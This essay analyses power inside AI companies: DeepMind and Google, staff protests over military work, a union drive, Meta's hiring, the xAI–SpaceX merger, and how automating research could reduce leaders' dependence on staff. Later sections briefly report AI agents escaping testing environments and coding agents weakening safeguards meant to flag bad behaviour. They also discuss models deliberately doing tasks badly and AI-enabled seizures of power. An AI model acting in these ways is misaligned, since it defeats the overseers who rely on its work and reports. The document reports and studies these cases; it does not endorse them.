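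### DeepMind before and after ChatGPT

| | 2014–2022 | 2023–2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uncertainty | How to build AGI, which Google's business did not yet need | Whether chatbots would draw users away from Google's search engine | Whether Google could catch up in coding |
| Coping | Famous results in games and biology | Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals | Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late |
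| Centrality | Low | High, as Gemini went into Google's products | High |
| Substitutes | Google Brain | No comparable team inside Google | No comparable team, but rivals were hiring its researchers |

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, DeepMind met only part of one condition. Its scientists solved problems nobody else could, including predicting protein structures. But if they had all stopped work, Google's search and advertising would have continued, and Google Brain could have supplied most of the AI Google's products needed. The theory correctly implies that DeepMind would be in a weak position when it asked for independence.

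ChatGPT then threatened Google's core business, and Google declared a "code red". Mallaby told Axios that the surprise was how effectively "Google plus Demis counterpunched". By the end of 2025, OpenAI had declared its own code red in response to Gemini, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). The theory predicts the rise in Hassabis's influence, because DeepMind had become central and the merger had removed its internal rival.

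But gaining power inside Google did not bring DeepMind closer to independence. It had little to bargain with while it contributed little to Google's products, and once it became very important to them, Google had much more reason to keep control of it.

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, took over daily operations as a senior vice-president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers saw this as a shift of power from London to California. One said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

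The change fits the theory, since DeepMind was coping less well with the uncertainty Google cared about most. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates, and engineers blamed Google for neglecting coding. But Hassabis wrote that he had decided to hand over daily operations to focus on "the big picture". A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving and said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. The accounts of three anonymous engineers cannot settle whether power was moving, though the missing chief executive's title is a fact that does not depend on their interpretation.

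Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left on the same day with three senior colleagues to start Discovery Loop. Google will invest in the new company, a public benefit corporation, and supply it with computing, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Dean said the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. By resigning, the four got something close to what DeepMind's founders had failed to get in years of negotiation, although they will still depend on Google for money and computing. Google said the two announcements were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

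### Google's staff and military work

Google's employees have had one clear victory in opposing military contracts. In April 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Pichai to withdraw from Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". About a dozen people resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018).

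Executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) found that Google expected it to bring in $250 million a year. The staff therefore made Google give up significant future revenue. That June, Google also published principles that ruled out AI for many kinds of weapons and surveillance (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*).

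Later protests achieved much less. TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts, but the company did not end them. In February 2025 Google deleted the pledge about weapons from its principles.

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse a deal to put Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks. More than 20 of them were directors or vice-presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* explains their argument that Google could not monitor how the military used its AI on networks cut off from the internet, so it would have to trust the military to respect any limits. Within days Google signed the deal, which let the Pentagon use Gemini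 for any lawful government purpose.

| | Maven, 2018 | Classified networks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | More than 600 |
| Approximate share of Alphabet's staff | 5% | 0.3% |
| Google's stated policy | Staff pressure produced a pledge on weapons | Google had already deleted the pledge |
| Competitors | Few offered comparable AI | OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals |
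| Result | Google let the contract lapse | Google went ahead |

Competition between companies may matter more than the fall in numbers. In 2018 Google's staff could believe that a refusal would hold the Pentagon back. By 2026 several companies were ready to take Google's place, and Anthropic's blacklisting had just shown that a company could be punished for refusing. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that the employees had limited leverage.

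Some of the objectors left. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June. He had spent months arguing internally and had tried to enlist Dean, who had signed the court brief supporting Anthropic. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she urged her colleagues to "stay human".

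Google defends the work as support for national security. A spokeswoman said in April that the company still believed AI should not carry out domestic mass surveillance, or control weapons without appropriate human oversight. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

### The union at DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff next tried to win a legal right to bargain. Members of the Communication Workers Union there voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, and in May 2026 their union and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 employees. A DeepMind spokesperson pointed out to Fortune (2026) that the staff as a whole had not voted. The result is therefore weak evidence of support among employees outside the union.

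The organisers wanted Google to stop supplying the military, restore its pledge on weapons and create an independent ethics body, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*. The proposed body resembled what DeepMind's founders thought Google had promised them in 2014. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediator.

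The talks failed. A union official said management had sent HR staff who treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot binding on the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

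Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, says the union would represent 1,200 employees and needs more votes for than against to win recognition, which would give it the right to negotiate. The organisers hope that over half will vote. If exactly 600 did, 301 votes could win recognition for everyone, but 301 people are only a quarter of those represented and may be too few to make a threat to stop work believable.

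Winning union recognition may not give staff a say over military contracts. British law requires an employer forced to recognise a union to negotiate only about pay, hours and holidays, and Google says talks should be limited to those subjects. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, which Google would have to grant voluntarily or under pressure. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need constant maintenance, but she said a strike was not close. Steinhorn is sympathetic to the union, and her two sources inside DeepMind both support it.

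The campaign has already won a smaller concession. Liguori published her employment contract, which banned her for life from criticising DeepMind. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google said that it did not enforce the ban against former employees and had removed it from new contracts, while researchers asked it to change the old ones too. Google gave up little by doing this, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its exit agreements in 2024. Google has also let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, but Stan attributes this to a new law that gives unions access to workplaces (*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

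### Meta's offers to researchers

Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Zuckerberg set out to hire a new team, contacting many researchers himself. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people could get such sums. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years, then accepted when Zuckerberg doubled the offer.

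| Researcher | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shengjia Zhao, from OpenAI | Became the new unit's chief scientist in July 2025 |
| Avi Verma and Ethan Knight | Went back to OpenAI after less than a month |
| Andrew Tulloch, from Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines | Reportedly refused a very large offer in the summer, then joined in October |
| Yann LeCun, at Meta since 2013 | Announced in November 2025 that he would leave to start a company |

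These sums are less extravagant compared with Meta's other costs. If Meta hired 50 researchers at $100 million each over four years, it would pay them $1.25 billion a year. That is less than 2% of the about $72 billion it spent on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. The hiring would pay for itself if the researchers made that spending even 2% more productive.

Other companies had to decide whether to compete. DeepMind raised pay and offered some staff large retention bonuses. Dario Amodei said Anthropic would not match individual offers because that would be unfair to equally good colleagues.

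The new arrivals also reduced the power of researchers already at Meta. In Hickson and colleagues' terms, Zuckerberg had found substitutes for them. LeCun had won computing's highest award and led Meta's AI research for years, but after the reorganisation he reported to Wang. He later told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved with Llama 4. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division but spared the team of new recruits.

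Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares but controls about 61% of the votes. A researcher with a rare skill can bargain with him over pay, computing power and whom to report to, and has the most leverage just before signing. After that, the researcher's influence lasts only as long as Zuckerberg wants it to. Sutskever had taken his disagreement to OpenAI's board, but LeCun could not do the same at Meta because its directors lacked the power to overrule Zuckerberg.

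### xAI's founders and the merger with SpaceX

Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders, several of whom had worked at DeepMind, Google or OpenAI. All eleven had left by the end of March 2026, according to press reports.

| When they left | Co-founders | Reasons they gave or plans they announced |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Kyle Kosic | Returned to OpenAI |
| 2025 | Christian Szegedy, Igor Babuschkin | Szegedy joined a start-up; Babuschkin set up an investment firm with an interest in AI safety |
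| January 2026 | Greg Yang | Illness |
| February 2026 | Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba, Toby Pohlen | Friendly farewells with few details |
| March 2026 | Zihang Dai, Guodong Zhang, Manuel Kroiss, Ross Nordeen | Little public explanation |

Seven of the eleven co-founders left in the two months after SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Musk said he had reorganised the company to work faster, which had meant parting with some people. In March he wrote that xAI had not been built correctly the first time and he was rebuilding it from its foundations. So some may have resigned and others lost their jobs. People leaving a rich and litigious employer also have good reason to be polite in public. The merger gave the co-founders shares in a company that was about to list, which made it easier for them to afford to leave.

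The merger valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders received a fifth of the combined company. Musk argued that AI would eventually need data centres in space. xAI was also spending far more than it earned, and SpaceX could cover xAI's losses.

Musk ran both companies, so nobody independent of him bargained over the price on either side. If xAI was really worth only $125 billion, the combined company would be worth $1.125 trillion. The fifth that went to xAI's shareholders would be worth $225 billion, a gain of $100 billion at the expense of SpaceX's shareholders. An owner with 40% of SpaceX and 50% of xAI would lose $40 billion on the SpaceX shares and gain $50 billion on the xAI shares, while someone who held only SpaceX shares would lose money. The true value of xAI is unknown, and the price may have been fair, but outside shareholders had little way to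 contest it.

Musk had used the same freedom before. CNBC reported that xAI, which began as a public benefit corporation, had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. In March 2025 he merged xAI with X, the social network he also controlled. He had to move more slowly at Tesla, where he lacks a majority of the votes. Shareholders held an advisory vote in November 2025 on whether the carmaker should invest in xAI. More votes were cast in favour than against, though many shareholders abstained, and Tesla invested $2 billion two months later.

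Musk's co-founders left xAI, as Sutskever and Brockman could have left OpenAI in 2017, and Musk kept the company, its computers and its name.

### What departures cost an owner

An owner with a majority of the votes keeps control even if staff leave, but can lose a great deal of money. If a mass resignation cut 10% from the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, an owner with 13% of the shares would lose $19.5 billion. OpenAI's directors gave in to their staff in 2023, but a controlling owner who faced the same threat could accept the loss, hire replacements and wait.

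But replacing people is expensive. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the technology behind modern chatbots. He became a co-leader of Gemini, then left for OpenAI in June 2026. The same week, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that some colleagues wanted shares in companies that were about to go public, which a bonus from Google could not easily match. Company sources told Axios that low morale was one reason Gemini was late.

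The evidence from xAI and Meta suggests that a rich owner can recover. SpaceX's $75 billion listing came less than three months after the last co-founder reportedly left xAI. In August, Micah Hill-Smith of the testing company Artificial Analysis told Nolan that the best models from xAI and Meta ranked above the strongest one Google had released. xAI evidently built competitive models despite losing its co-founders, though it might have built better ones if they had stayed.

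Owners also lose criticism when employees resign, and that loss is harder to measure. Turner and Liguori had objected inside DeepMind before they resigned, and their remaining colleagues have seen how little the objections achieved. As Hirschman warned, the people who care most about a problem tend to leave first. An owner whom nobody can dismiss depends more than other leaders on staff who will report bad news, because no board or shareholder can force a correction.

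### The case for one person deciding

A company controlled by one person can move quickly. Musk's xAI built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 AI processors, in 122 days, when such projects commonly took years. Zuckerberg decided within weeks to spend billions of dollars on a new team. By contrast, DeepMind's founders and Google negotiated for years over a structure that they never adopted. A leader who needs nobody's consent has an advantage when a few months can decide which company has the best model.

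A secure owner can also stick to a plan that investors dislike. Zuckerberg kept spending on virtual reality after Meta's shares fell by more than half in 2022. The same security could protect an owner who delayed a dangerous model at great cost, whereas an ordinary chief executive might be fired for it. An owner with a large stake also loses their own money when their mistakes hurt the company, unlike a nonprofit's directors.

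All of these advantages depend on the owner's judgment, because an owner who can delay a dangerous model unopposed can also release one. Meta's virtual reality division has lost more than $70 billion since 2020, and a board with the power to stop the losses might have done so sooner. xAI saved time in Memphis partly by running gas turbines before it had a permit for them, which put some of the burden on its neighbours.

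It is also doubtful that concentrated power makes a company decide faster. Kathleen Eisenhardt, whose work with Bourgeois linked powerful chief executives to office politics, studied the speed of decisions in the same industry in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989). The quickest teams considered more alternatives and used more up-to-date information than the slow ones, and their chief executives took advice before deciding. Her sample was small, and microcomputer firms did not have to build data centres, but Google's trouble with coding is consistent with her findings. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the company had been preoccupied with search and chat while its rivals moved ahead, and had taken months to notice.

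## How automating staff work could change whom leaders need

Musk kept control of xAI after all eleven co-founders had left, because he had the votes and could afford to hire replacements. Leaders with fewer votes have had to worry more about losing their staff. That could change if AI systems become able to replace the people who build them. The argument has three premises:

1. Staff can restrain a company's leaders because the company needs their work.
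2. AI systems do a growing share of that work.
3. AI systems will follow instructions that staff might have refused.

If all three premises are true, leaders will need the consent of fewer people. The best evidence for the first is the 2023 staff letter that helped bring Altman back to OpenAI. *Machine organizations*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's employees hold most of the power in the company because they can stop working at any time. *AI safety has 12 months left* adds that a threat to leave works only if the company would struggle to replace the people making it.

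In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that people trying to take power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. They write about governments and armies as well as AI companies.

A company could become less dependent on its staff without anyone seeking more power. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* points out that software experts cost far more than AI, and that a company which keeps them for oversight may fall behind competitors that don't. A company could also keep its employees but move them away from the important work. Either way, fewer people would be able to see what the company was doing and object or alert outsiders.

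### Few supporters or many

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, explains why it matters how many people a leader needs. In their selectorate theory, the selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part whose support the leader needs to stay in office. That coalition might be about half the voters in a democracy, or a few generals in a military dictatorship.

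Leaders can reward their supporters with private benefits, such as cash, or with shared benefits that everyone enjoys, such as good roads. Each extra supporter adds to the cost of private benefits, but a road costs the same however many supporters use it.

Suppose a leader can spend $100 million either on cash for supporters or on a shared project worth $500,000 to each person in the organisation.

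| Supporters needed | Cash for each supporter | Value of the shared project to each | What supporters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 | The project |
| 20 | $5 million | $500,000 | Cash |

Supporters do equally well under either option when the leader needs 200 of them. If the number needed falls from 1,000 to 20, the leader has reason to drop the project even without a change in character, and the 980 people no longer needed each lose $500,000.

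Members of a small coalition also have more reason to stay loyal. A challenger may promise them a place but choose other people after winning. If the selectorate has 2,000 members and the challenger chooses at random, a defector has a 1% chance of a lasting place in a coalition of 20, but a 50% chance in a coalition of 1,000. A leader who needs only 20 people can therefore keep them for less than $5 million each and spend the rest of the money as he likes.

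Selectorate theory implies that an AI company that came to depend on fewer people would offer more private benefits, such as retention bonuses for star researchers. It would also make fewer safety commitments, which are a shared benefit, at least for the employees who care about them.

The theory should be applied to companies with caution. The original tests were mainly on countries, and Clarke and Stone (2008) argued in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that those tests did not properly separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy. Unlike citizens, employees can usually move to a competitor, so even a leader who does not need their political support has to pay them a competitive wage.

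### How much of the work AI does

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts AI that improves AI at the core of the business plan in its listing document, and warns there that without such AI it will lose to its rivals.

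The figures below come from OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives most of them, and the August running-time figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time at OpenAI, in eight-hour days per researcher per day | 3.1 (August) | 5.7 (October) | Measures activity, not useful results |
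| Delegated tasks of 2–4 human hours that OpenAI's agents finished unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | Staff may have delegated different tasks |
| Delegated tasks of 4–8 human hours finished unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) | The same |
| Anthropic's research and development work led by Claude | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | Relies partly on Claude's own ratings |

Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises, so the 26% figure does not mean that Anthropic could do without 26% of its researchers. Running time is an even worse measure of how many people could be replaced, as Jungco (2026) warns in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

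METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR had no control group and called its judgment substantially uncertain.

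*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. For staff in legal roles, the increase was 13-fold. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds that by October the median researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at the prices customers pay. By comparison, an engineer paid $800,000 a year, the figure reported for OpenAI in 2023, costs $3,200 a day over 250 working days. Running the agents probably costs OpenAI much less than its list price.

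People still do most of the planning. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and that people set research priorities and decide whether to release a model. In the six months to July, agents needed at least one human intervention on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Epoch tested six leading models on its own work in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and that none met its standard for an employee.

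The agents' results also vary by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) puts their success rate without human help at 79% for watching training runs for problems, but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. This fits an OpenAI insider's prediction, in The Hans India's *Why AI May Replace Researchers Before Engineers, According to an OpenAI Insider*, that the complexity of AI companies' infrastructure would protect the engineers who build it.

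The second premise is therefore true, but AI has not yet made most researchers dispensable.

### Headcount, pay and bargaining power

There is little public evidence that researchers have lost jobs or pay to AI. OpenAI's effort on safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September 2026, partly because it hired more people. Companies were also still competing for famous researchers that summer, though this is weak evidence of demand for less famous ones.

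In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or four colleagues in a team of ten, to keep the best agents for three months. This hints at how staff value one another's work, though the question was hypothetical and respondents weren't choosing which colleagues would go. If managers feel the same way, they have less to fear than they used to when four members of a team of ten threaten to resign.

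Headcount could also be a misleading warning sign. Fourie's *AI and the Research Team* models a laboratory that takes on more projects because AI makes each one cheaper, but needs fewer people for each. In the model, teams can grow until AI covers nearly all the work that can be written down as a procedure, and then shrink.

Suppose a laboratory runs ten projects with ten people each. AI then does 80% of the work, so each project needs only two people, and the laboratory expands to 80 projects. It now employs 160 people instead of 100. If AI later does 99% of the work and the laboratory runs 400 projects, the laboratory needs only 40 people. Employees who watched only the headcount would think their position was improving until shortly before the laboratory needed far fewer of them.

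### The experts who remain

Automation could make the remaining experts more powerful. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. If agents can do nine of the ten steps in developing a model, the few people who can do the tenth can still stop the project, and stopping it sets the company back further than before because the rest of the work moves so fast. In Hickson and colleagues' terms, these people are central and hard to replace.

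This is a good objection to the claim that all staff will lose their leverage, but it fits the claim that leaders will need fewer people. Selectorate theory predicts that leaders would keep those few loyal with private rewards. The experts might use their power to protect everyone else, but they would give up a lot of money to do so.

A small group can also organise more easily than a large one, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Twenty experts could agree on a demand in one meeting, whereas OpenAI's staff needed a public letter and a weekend of pressure. But a leader can negotiate with twenty people one at a time, and *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* notes that a whole company is harder to buy off or threaten than one person.

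### Suppliers, regulators, customers and boards

A company without researchers would still depend on its cloud partners for computing power, perhaps even more than before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that labour would have to speed up about fivefold to double the overall pace of AI progress. Progress also depends on computing power, and faster researchers soon have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

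Regulators also keep their powers. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards. Customers can also switch to other companies.

Outsiders such as cloud providers, customers and regulators can constrain a leader, but they are a poor substitute for staff as a check. A cloud provider mainly wants the AI company to pay its bills, and a customer wants a good product. *Machine organizations* argues that customers might not notice if OpenAI replaced its researchers with AI. Regulators have broader concerns, but they often learn of problems from employees, and California's whistleblower protections are of little use if a company has hardly any employees left to report them.

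Automation could also strengthen a board against its chief executive. If AI had done most of OpenAI's work in 2023, the company could have carried on without the employees who supported Altman, provided the directors controlled who could instruct the systems. If staff lost their leverage, it would therefore help whoever controls the systems. At OpenAI that might be the Foundation's directors, while at Meta and SpaceX the owner already has the final say.

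### Systems that refuse

The third premise is that AI systems do as they are told. Anthropic has tried to make this false in some cases. Its 2026 constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, compares Claude to the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed. It tells Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, even if Anthropic asks.

A model might also accept a task and deliberately do it badly, which would be harder for a company to notice than a refusal.

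A model's refusal is a weaker check than an employee's. A company can retrain the model or use another one, and Anthropic builds some specialised models that its constitution does not cover. An employee who resigns can still tell others why.

*Machine organizations* predicts that current methods for making models follow human intentions will fail and that power will pass from employees to the models. Leaders would then need the cooperation of their AI systems, and neither leaders nor staff would be in charge. Even if models don't gain that power, unreliable AI gives leaders a reason to keep people who can check it. EconoTimes mentions an October incident in which two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour.

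### Safeguards and their costs

If only a few executives can use a company's best model, they gain an advantage over their colleagues and the board. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several groups access to the strongest systems so that they can check what leaders are doing. Wider access also makes leaks and misuse more likely. In August 2026 OpenAI instead restricted Astra to more secure research environments after finding preliminary evidence of critical cyber capabilities. The computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, though researchers moved most of the freed computing to other models.

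A company could log every request its executives make to its models and let a board committee or an outside auditor read the log. Reviewing only executives' requests would take far fewer people than reviewing everyone's. At 5.7 agent workdays each, 1,000 researchers produce 5,700 a day, which would take 114 reviewers if each could check 50 a day. Twenty executives with the same usage would need two or three reviewers. But the log would contain legal advice, personnel matters and trade secrets, and it would miss requests that subordinates made on an executive's behalf.

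**A guaranteed human workforce.** *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* suggests keeping enough people involved in AI development to preserve internal debate and whistleblowing. Employing 500 people at $800,000 a year would cost $100 million a quarter, about 0.6% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026. Delay would be a bigger drawback than the expense if people had to understand and approve work that AI could finish without them. A company could also meet a staffing requirement without preserving debate or whistleblowing, by employing people who approve everything.

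Brookings' *Researchers united* describes the possibility of employees electing a director or forming works councils, through which staff advise executives. An employee's vote still counts when AI can do their job, whereas a threat to leave loses its force. Anthropic's staff already have a limited vote of this kind on one board seat. But managers decide whom to employ, so they can reduce the number of voters, and employees with valuable shares may vote for growth over caution.

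**Outside assessment.** Evaluators can tell the public how far automation has gone. OpenAI has called for a law requiring AI companies to track and publish their progress towards AI that improves itself. Companies fear that such disclosures would help their competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose the removal because it had secured the right to do so beforehand.

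Staff are in the best position to demand these safeguards while companies still need most of their employees. But the danger is also easiest to dismiss then, because hiring continues and pay is high. If Fourie's model is right, headcount would not begin to fall until AI was doing nearly all of the work.
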